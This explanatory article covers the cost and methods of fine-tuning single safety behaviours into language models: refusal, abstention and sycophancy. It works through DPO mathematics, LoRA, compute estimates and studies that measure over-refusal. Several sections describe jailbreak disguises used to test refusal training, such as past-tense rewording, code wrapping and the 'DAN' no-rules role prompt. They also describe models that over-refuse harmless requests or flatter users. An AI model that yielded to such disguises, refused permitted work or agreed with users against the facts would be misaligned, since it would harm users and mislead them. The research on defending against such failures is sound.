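# How Cheaply One Safety Behaviour Can Be Trained Into a Language Model

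## What it means to train one safety behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers usually also want the model to refuse to help with a burglary, to answer "I don't know" when it can't reliably give somebody's birthday, and to correct a user who has a fact wrong. Each of these is a safety property, meaning one measurable behaviour that a developer wants to change. A common way to change it is fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on a small, chosen dataset. Some of these datasets hold only a few hundred examples, and two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) can be enough to train on them. Whether that makes the behaviour cheap to train depends on which costs one counts and what one accepts as success.

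### How a model is made

Most of the computing goes into pretraining, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to make the actual next token in an enormous body of text slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of grammar and fact but treats an instruction as text to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a three-billion-parameter base model. Given "Write a thank-you note to the neighbours", a base model may add "and post it before Friday", as if it were completing a to-do list.

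Instruction tuning deals with that problem. Developers collect instructions, pair each one with a good answer, and train the model to produce that answer. This method is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model learns by imitating examples. It is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text.

The next stage is preference training, which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, a separate reward model learned to predict which answers people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Some developers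 add a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

The proportions between these stages are very lopsided. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of one model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Post-training, the collective name for everything afterwards, took about nine. At $2 per GPU-hour the whole job would cost $2.75 million. The token counts are further apart still: for the smaller Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining against 45 billion of post-training, which is less than one per cent. InstructGPT shows the same pattern in raw computing.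 Türkoğlu cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days for its supervised stage and 60 for its reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a whole day.)

Fine-tuning for a single behaviour repeats one of the later steps of training on a much smaller scale. The developer gathers examples of the wanted behaviour and runs SFT or DPO on them, often with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A few hundred examples can change which of its possible answers a model gives most often, though they are too few to teach it much about the world.

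Studies start from different kinds of model, which matters when comparing their results. Some take a finished chat model, which has usually had some refusal training already, and train it further. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, started from base models, which have had no refusal training. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, so that the models learned to follow instructions and to refuse some of them in the same run.

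### Three behaviours and their measures

Refusal means declining a harmful request. If a user asks how to break into a house, a model with this behaviour apologises and perhaps offers help with something legal. Testers put a set of harmful requests to the model, some plain and some in disguise (a burglary manual as a scene in a novel, say), and count how many get an unsafe answer. That share is the attack success rate. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use the name "harmful compliance rate" and write it as a conditional probability:

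P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

The opposite failure is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests:

P(refusal | harmless request)

Bianchi and colleagues tested for over-refusal with prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", which a model may refuse because of the word "shoot".

Both formulas depend on a judgement about whether an answer is unsafe, and studies make that judgement in different ways. For one of their test sets, Bianchi and colleagues counted replies that began with "No" or "I am sorry"; for others, they trained a second model to score harmfulness. Al Hasan and Biswas had two large language models label every answer. The models' labels largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. Two studies may therefore report different attack success rates because they judged answers differently, even if the models they tested behaved alike.

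Hallucination has a looser definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but false statements. A typical example, from Alansari and Luqman's survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), is the answer that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, when it is Riyadh. But researchers also use the word for text that departs from a document the user has supplied, so even a true statement can count as a hallucination if the document does not contain it. The drop that Türkoğlu reports, from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT, concerned additions of this sort and does not measure how often either model got a fact such as a capital city wrong.

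The alternative to a false answer is abstention: the model replies that it does not know. Once abstention is possible there are several ways to count. The simplest is the share of all answers that state falsehoods. Another looks only at the questions that the model failed to get right, and asks how often it answered wrongly when it could have abstained. The benchmark paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate in this way:

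hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. The formula does not include the number of correct answers.

The choice makes a large difference to the numbers. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Counted over all questions, the rates of falsehood are 75% and 26%, but under the *AA-Omniscience* formula they are 99% and 33%. Some abstention tests are stricter. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions with no supporting evidence, where any answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one.

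The OpenAI figures also help to explain why models guess so much. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy scoring generally favours guessing, because most popular benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. A model that guesses at a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, but it will never score by admitting ignorance. Training a model to abstain therefore works against the accuracy score that most leaderboards use to rank models.

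Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes "I'm fairly sure the Danube runs through Paris, isn't that right?" A sycophantic model agrees, even though it names the Seine when asked neutrally. Testers need the neutral version to tell sycophancy from ignorance, so they usually ask each question twice, once plainly and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. In a variant, the user objects after the model answers correctly, and testers count how often the model backs down. Flattery, such as lavish praise for a weak poem, is harder to count because there is no correct answer to compare it with, so testers have to rely on a judge.

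### Why one score is not enough

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, because it never gives an unsafe answer. It is also useless, with an over-refusal rate of 100%. Nobody would release it, but it is easy to accidentally train a model that refuses too many harmless requests, and this looks like pure improvement if only the attack success rate is measured.

A model's refusal rate, on its own, is weak evidence of how safe it is. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models, most of them from older generations. One of these models, Airavata, refused about 41% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to about 12% of the harmful ones.

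Hallucination rates have the same flaw, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything states no falsehoods. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%) but was not among the top three on the net score, which also gives credit for right answers. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, a different model leads on each of three measures: Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score.

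Abstention is still a legitimate way to reduce hallucination. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whose answers matched the reference descriptions equally often, at 38.8%. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on almost 59%, because Llama abstained more. With equal knowledge and fewer falsehoods, Llama is plainly the better model to ask. However, Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the same questions, and with a rate that high we would want to know how many of them it could have answered.

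For sycophancy, the degenerate case is a model that never gives in to a mistaken user because it contradicts everybody. A fair test therefore has to include some users who are right, to check that the model still accepts valid corrections.

### What "cheap" can mean

Calling a behaviour "cheap" to train most often means that it takes few examples. Bianchi and colleagues used at most 2,000 safety examples and found that 500 to 1,000 made a substantial difference. Ordinary post-training uses far more. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) documents a seven-billion-parameter model whose instruction-following version was trained on about 2.15 million supervised examples and 260,000 preference pairs. A larger set is not always better, however. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which 9,000 selected conversations gave better results on chatbot benchmarks than 450,000 examples from a public instruction collection.

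The claim that such training needs little computing is a separate one. Bianchi and colleagues trained each model on two GPUs of a kind that fits in a workstation. But the cost of one run can understate the total, because developers rarely get the settings right first time. For the supervised stage of the large Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At their own price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $74,000, roughly four times the cost of a single run. Trying several settings multiplies the cost of a small fine-tuning job in the same way, but the cost of each run is much lower.

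Published figures tend to leave out the cost of human labour. Türkoğlu points out that InstructGPT's modest computing figures exclude the work of about 40 people who wrote and ranked answers. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the 2,000 safe answers, but the questions came from a collection that Anthropic had paid people to build by provoking a model into harmful replies. The researchers also reviewed the generated answers by hand, assembled the test sets and compared responses themselves. Their few hundred examples were cheap partly because Anthropic had already paid for the expensive part, collecting the questions. For a behaviour with no such collection, a project could need just as few examples and still cost a good deal more.

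Testing a safety behaviour can take more work than training it. Al Hasan and Biswas collected over 7.1 million answers and about 14.3 million judgements to audit 21 models. Testing one fine-tuned model takes far less data, but it still requires harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and a judge that someone has checked for accuracy.

### What counts as success

The easiest success to show is a better score on test items that resemble the training data. For example, a developer might train a model on part of a collection of harmful requests and test it on the rest. An improvement on this test is real, but it doesn't show how far the behaviour extends beyond similar requests.

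Transfer is improvement in situations that the training data did not contain, and even small changes in the form of a request can weaken it. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote their training questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the original questions instead complied with unsafe instructions more often, even though the topics were the same. They also found that, before any safety training, a model would disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion but argue for the same claim when told to. A tester who used only the opinion questions would have missed this problem. Their tests did not include deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, which require a harder kind of transfer than direct requests do.

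A behaviour that passes all of these tests may still be lost in later training. If a company further trains a model that refuses reliably on its own customer-service transcripts, the weights change again, and nothing in the new data reinforces the refusals unless the company adds refusal examples. To find out whether a behaviour survives later training, researchers therefore need a separate experiment in which they train the behaviour, train the model on something else, and then repeat the original test.

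## How preference training works and what it costs

DPO needs a language model that already follows instructions and a set of preference pairs. In a pair meant to train refusal, the prompt might be "How do I break into a house?", the better answer a refusal and the worse answer a list of burglary tips. SFT would use only the refusal. Its loss, the number that training drives down, adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the example answer:

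SFT loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the answer, and π is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Training on this loss makes the refusal more likely. The burglary tips don't appear in the formula, so training doesn't directly make them less likely. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) note a similar problem in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. Imitation reinforces good examples but has no direct way to make a fluent, wrong answer less likely.

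### From a reward model to one formula

Reinforcement learning can push bad answers down, but it needs a separate reward model. That model gives each answer y a score r(x, y), and developers fit the scores to the pairs so that

P(raters prefer y⁺ to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. While reinforcement learning moves the language model towards high-scoring answers, a penalty, multiplied by a constant β, keeps it close to the reference model, the frozen copy from which it started. For safety, a method called Safe RLHF adds yet another network, a cost model that scores how harmful an answer is.

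Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave the reward model out. For any reward function, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, it takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the formula also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the two models:

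r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Apart from the constant β, the loss uses only probabilities that one of two language models can compute directly. π(y⁺|x) is the probability of the whole better answer under the model in training, and π_ref(y⁺|x) is the probability of the same text under the reference model. Each log-ratio measures how much training has changed an answer's probability. Zero means no change, and a positive number means the answer has become more likely. The difference in the square brackets is the margin. β sets how large a margin the model needs before the loss becomes small, so a low β lets the model move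 further from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning in tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. There is similar evidence for safety. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) swapped or dropped pairs so that an unsafe answer never counted as the better one, and enlarged the margin that a safe answer needs over an unsafe one. Human annotators gave the resulting model a safety score of 0.943, against 0.932 for Safe RLHF, which uses extra networks. But the SafeDPO model also refused 12.4% of the prompts in a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

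### One pair, worked through

This example uses β = 0.1. Before the first training step, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693.

Suppose that after some training the better answer, the refusal, has a log-ratio of +2, and the worse one, the burglary tips, has −8. The refusal is now about 7 times as likely as it was before training, and the burglary tips are about 3,000 times less likely. The margin is 2 − (−8) = 10. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 1, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313.

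The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small drop in each token's probability can lower the answer's probability by a factor of 3,000. If the tips run to 500 tokens, each token only has to lose about 1.6% of its probability on average. This is partly why small adjustments to the weights can reverse which of two answers a model is more likely to give.

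The size of each adjustment depends on the gradient, the direction and steepness with which the loss changes as the weights change. For DPO it is

gradient = −β × σ(−β × margin) × [ gradient of log π(y⁺|x) − gradient of log π(y⁻|x) ]

The square brackets contain one push up for the better answer and one push down for the worse. The middle factor is a weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair:

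| Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−β × margin) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round (the first row) affect training most, and once a pair's margin reaches 50 it has almost no further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

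### When both answers become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin, which is a difference. If the refusal had fallen by 2 and the tips by 12, the margin would still be 10 and the loss still 0.313. Both answers would be less likely than before training, and since probabilities add up to one, some third answer would have become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the third answer is another refusal in slightly different words, but a serious problem if it is a different list of burglary tips.

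They first produced the effect in about the simplest setting possible, with one prompt and single-token answers. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a statement. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained.

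An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and scores a token by multiplying its vector with another one that represents the text so far. In this example, the vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (3, 0), "Never" is (4, 1) and "Yes" is (−3, 0). To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the text vector along the difference between them, which is (−1, −1). That changes the score of "Never" by −5, of "No" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained 2 on "Never", which lowers the loss, but the model has also moved towards "Yes", because "Never" is the more negative word and moving away from it means moving away from negation.

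Preference training meant to make a model refuse more can make it refuse less. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, had each model write two answers to every harmful prompt, and used a judge model to mark refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. A second model then picked the better of the two, and the researchers ran DPO on the resulting pairs. Gemma-2B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall.

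To fix this, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair were, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. Refusal rates then rose, so a few pairs of clearly different answers worked better here than many pairs of near-duplicates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the better answer, prevented the drop but raised refusal less than filtering did.

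Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several candidates besides similar answers, including the initial SFT model and limited model capacity. The one-prompt experiment shows that displacement can occur without a large dataset or long answers, though these may still make it worse. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another candidate, the "squeezing effect": making a rejected answer less likely also makes many alternatives less likely, and the probability moves to whatever was already most likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes displacement to DPO's implicit reward, which does not properly account for answers outside the pairs. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because the reward model scores whatever the language model currently writes, including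 any third answer that starts to become more likely.

Some proposed fixes change the loss itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports less displacement with a modified loss, but its main experiments cover one model and one dataset. For someone training a single behaviour, checking the pairs is the simpler precaution. Tracking the probability of the better answer during training also helps, since the loss alone would not reveal the problem.

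### Training a fraction of the weights

LoRA reduces the number of weights that training has to change. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. In its place, LoRA trains 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 16. The added matrices are called an adapter. A rank-1 adapter across all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines. That is roughly 0.04% of the model.

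LoRA mainly saves memory. Training has to store a gradient and some running averages for every weight it changes, often at higher precision than the weight itself, so full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the model. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported that the method cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and needed a third of the memory of full fine-tuning.

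A refusal dataset doesn't contain much to learn, so even a small adapter may have enough parameters. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts typical text at around 1 bit per token. By that rough measure, 2,000 pairs of 500-token answers contain about 2 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold 6 million, enough to memorise the whole dataset. In the company's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets as long as it covered all the layers, and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

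Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on refusal itself. They ran SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals, using three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that other developers had trained to reason through mathematics and code. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. They attribute this to refusal taking up very few dimensions of the weights, while full fine-tuning alters many more and damages other abilities. The advantage disappeared on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model without reasoning training, so rank 1 is not a safe default for every model. They also did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

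Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report the smallest update on record in this line of work, for mathematics, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They replaced LoRA's trainable matrices with fixed ones and trained only a short list of numbers that controls how to combine them. With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They hypothesise that in SFT the model has to learn the exact wording of every example, relevant or not, while in reinforcement learning it receives little more than "right" or "wrong".

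It isn't clear which side of that divide DPO falls on. The label on a pair is a single bit, but the gradient still depends on the exact wording of both answers. The result also concerns a skill the model largely had already. Chat models also already refuse to some degree, so the result is a suggestive comparison for refusal, but it doesn't measure refusal itself.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score equally.

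### The computing bill

As a rule of thumb, a DPO run takes about 8 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model being trained uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which is 2 operations. Working backwards through the network to find the gradients takes another 4, and running the reference model forwards takes another 2.

Take 2,000 pairs, with two answers of 500 tokens each, and a model of 8 billion parameters. The answers contain 2 million tokens, so one pass through the data takes

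8 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

An H100, a GPU common in data centres, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, the run would take a little over five minutes. It would cost about 18 cents at $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3. LoRA would shorten the run to around four minutes, because it skips the gradients for the original weights, and would make the job much easier to fit on one GPU.

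Pretraining has no reference model, so the factor is 6. For the same model and 15 trillion tokens, the amount that recent open models of this size have used, it comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This is between five and six million times as much. On the same assumptions, it would take 57 years on one H100 and cost about a million dollars.

Real training runs cost more than the formula suggests, but they are still cheap. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) report their costs in unusual detail in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They built a dataset called Egida and used DPO to make four chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which cut attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Depending on the amount of data, a training run took between 7.57 minutes and 1.59 hours of H100 time for the models with 7 and 8 billion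 parameters, and between 1.3 and 10.23 hours for those with 70 and 72 billion. At cloud prices, the longest runs would cost about $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the larger ones.

The main training sets had at most 6,410 pairs, for which the formula gives about 17 minutes on a small model, but the longest small-model run took more than five times that. The formula leaves out prompts, which can be long for jailbreaks, and some GPU time is also lost in coordinating several GPUs. The large models needed 64 GPUs at once to have enough memory, so the ten GPU-hours behind the $20 figure have to be rented from a provider with 64 GPUs available.

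### Labels, judges and tests

Preference training also requires producing the pairs. For Egida, the researchers put the training requests to each target model and kept its unsafe replies as the worse answers, which gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. Two other models wrote the 61,830 better answers. If those averaged 500 tokens, writing them took about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, over three times as many as the five-minute DPO run above. The researchers also reviewed 2,949 harmful requests by hand and sorted them into 27 topics.

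Existing labels are cheaper, but training on them may reward the wrong behaviour. Kim and colleagues ran ordinary DPO twice on the same public dataset of about 27,000 pairs. The model gave harmless answers to 14.5% of a set of unsafe prompts when the labels favoured the more helpful answer, and to 81.5% when they favoured the less harmful one. General preference data can also reduce factual accuracy. Chaduvula and colleagues found that ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of one seven-billion-parameter model from 18.2% to 23.8%, which they attribute to labels that favour fluent and confident answers.

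The labels were corrected automatically using GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, which marked each answer as factual or not. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs, more than human annotators could label on a small budget. But GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models' answers, so its factual errors could pass from the labels into the models and go unnoticed in the test. In a sample, its scores correlated well with human ones (r = 0.8), which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

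Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked their judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, more thoroughly. Five of them labelled answers to 1,000 requests, with three people labelling each answer. Excluding answers that people marked as uncertain, Llama Guard agreed with them 77.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another (75.5%). The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person, though people are not very reliable at this task. The check was also expensive compared with the training. If each of the 3,000 labels took a minute, the work took 50 hours and, even at $20 an hour, cost $1,000, fifty times the price of the largest training run.

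Testing took most of the computer time. Over the whole project, 270 training runs took 45 hours and 1,048 safety tests took 1,029 hours, a ratio of 23 to 1. But these are clock hours, and training used up to 64 GPUs at a time, so electricity is a fairer measure. The safety tests used 1,524 kilowatt-hours, about twice the 735 used for training. Checking that the models had kept their general abilities took another 141 hours.

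## Refusing harmful requests

If a training run costs a few dollars, much of the remaining expense is in the examples, so the number a model needs matters. Training sets for refusal range from ten examples to more than 300,000. The size varies partly because of what the starting model could already do, and partly because of how many harmless requests the developers were willing to let it refuse.

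### From 100 to 2,000 examples

In an early study from 2023, Bianchi and colleagues trained language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. For comparison, they also trained LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions alone, and judged 44 of its first 50 answers to a set of malicious instructions unsafe. Harmfulness scores fell with 100 safety examples, and most of the useful change came within the first 1,000. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B showed similar patterns.

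Average harmfulness scores are hard to translate into a number of bad answers. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, repeated the recipe and counted. They also tried a method that needs no good answers at all, only harmful prompts with harmful answers. These are easy to get. They fine-tuned a base model on ordinary instructions, put harmful prompts to it, and kept 1,000 answers that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged. Training then combined two terms:

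loss = SFT loss on ordinary examples + λ × penalty on harmful examples

For each harmful answer, the penalty is

penalty = −Σ ‖ e(yₜ) − Σ_w π(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) e(w) ‖²

Here e(w) is the embedding of token w, a vector that roughly captures its meaning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum is the average embedding of the possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. The penalty falls as this average moves away from the embedding of the token that comes next in the harmful answer. Training therefore also steers the model away from words with similar meanings, which a penalty on the exact wording would not do.

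This table gives the number of harmful answers from LLaMA-7B to 518 harmful test prompts:

| Safety examples per 20,000 ordinary ones | Imitating safe answers | Avoiding harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 5 |
| 300 | 50 | 4 |
| 500 | 27 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 |

With one safety example for every 200 ordinary ones, about 15% of answers were still harmful after training by imitation, compared with 1% after training with the new penalty. A simpler penalty on exact wording left 55 harmful answers, compared with 80 for imitation, so most of the new penalty's advantage came from its use of meaning. Of those 80 answers, 70 came from a single test of 178 prompts asking for hate speech. Imitating a hundred refusals was enough to prevent nearly all harmful answers on the other tests.

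All of these test prompts ask openly for something harmful.

### Disguised requests

The Egida experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues dealt with disguised requests. They used four chat models that had already had some refusal training, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B. To measure transfer, the researchers used different topics and disguises for training and testing. The training requests concerned violent crime, cybercrime, sexual content, hate, misinformation and self-harm. The test requests concerned weapons and drugs, non-violent crimes such as fraud, and health.

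The disguises used in training included putting a request in the past tense, wrapping it in Python or LaTeX code, and asking for the answer as a technical report. The researchers left the two disguises that had worked best on the original models out of training and used them for the test. One was the "DAN" prompt, which tells a model to play an AI with no rules.

Attack success fell by 10 to 30 points in three of the four models, and most of that drop came within the first 2,000 pairs. The fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B, improved at a roughly constant rate through the end of its data, so more data might have improved it further.

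Before this extra training, the larger models were clearly safer than the smaller ones, but how much a model gained from it depended more on its family than on its size. After 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, a model nine times its size. The developers had pretrained both families on at least 15 trillion tokens and had already given both a round of DPO. The researchers checked the developers' technical reports and found no explanation for the difference. The number of pairs that suffices for one family may therefore be a poor guide to another, which makes budgeting harder.

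The experiments also varied how many topics (one to six) and disguises (one to twelve) the training data covered. More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs mattered more. These models may already have been able to distinguish many kinds of harmful requests, so that training mainly made them refuse them. But a count of topics may also be too crude a measure of variety.

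These results depend on the judgments of Llama Guard, which matched people's about 78% of the time. Agreement with individual raters ranged from 74% to 81%, and it was lower on misinformation than on weapons or cybercrime. If Llama Guard makes the same kinds of mistake before and after training, its mistakes shrink the measured improvement and can't create one, so a drop of 10 to 30 points is probably real. But training makes stock refusals more common, and the assumption could fail if those are easier to classify than long answers. Gaps of two or three points between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

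### Choosing the examples

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, needed separate work. Developers often make small ones by training an existing model on the output of a large one, which undoes much of the earlier safety training. Training the model on short stock refusals can restore its safety, but *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that this can substantially reduce its reasoning ability. Researchers therefore began to write safety examples that include reasoning. SafeChain, an early dataset of this kind, has 40,000 examples.

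Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did better with 1,000 examples in *STAR-1*. They began with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. They gave each instruction to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, along with a written policy for that type of harm, and the model produced a chain of thought and an answer based on the policy. GPT-4o then scored every example out of ten for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 scored ten on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 were left.

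They tested the result on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using four sets of harmful prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 45% to 93%. With the same number of examples drawn at random from SafeChain, it rose to only 67%, which is 26 points lower. Using all 40,000 SafeChain examples brought it to 71%, a gain of less than four points from forty times as much data. Selecting examples by score mattered as well as the policies, because 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the same pipeline gave only 84%.

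Larger models started out safer and had less to gain. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 68% to 96%. Reasoning declined slightly in the four smaller models, by one to three points on average, and improved slightly in the largest.

The chain of thought was important for these models. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the training examples and kept only the final refusals, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 79% of the prompts. Ordinary chat models did better without it. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 91% of the prompts after training with the reasoning and 98% without it. The best type of training example therefore depends on how the model normally writes its answers.

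Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 examples in STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight workstation GPUs. But those examples are all that remained after DeepSeek-R1 wrote 41,000 chains of thought and GPT-4o scored them.

A successor from November 2026 selects examples without asking a language model for its opinion of each one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature might respond to text about biological weapons, another to punctuation. To find the features related to safety, they compared how often each one was active in harmful prompts and in ordinary ones:

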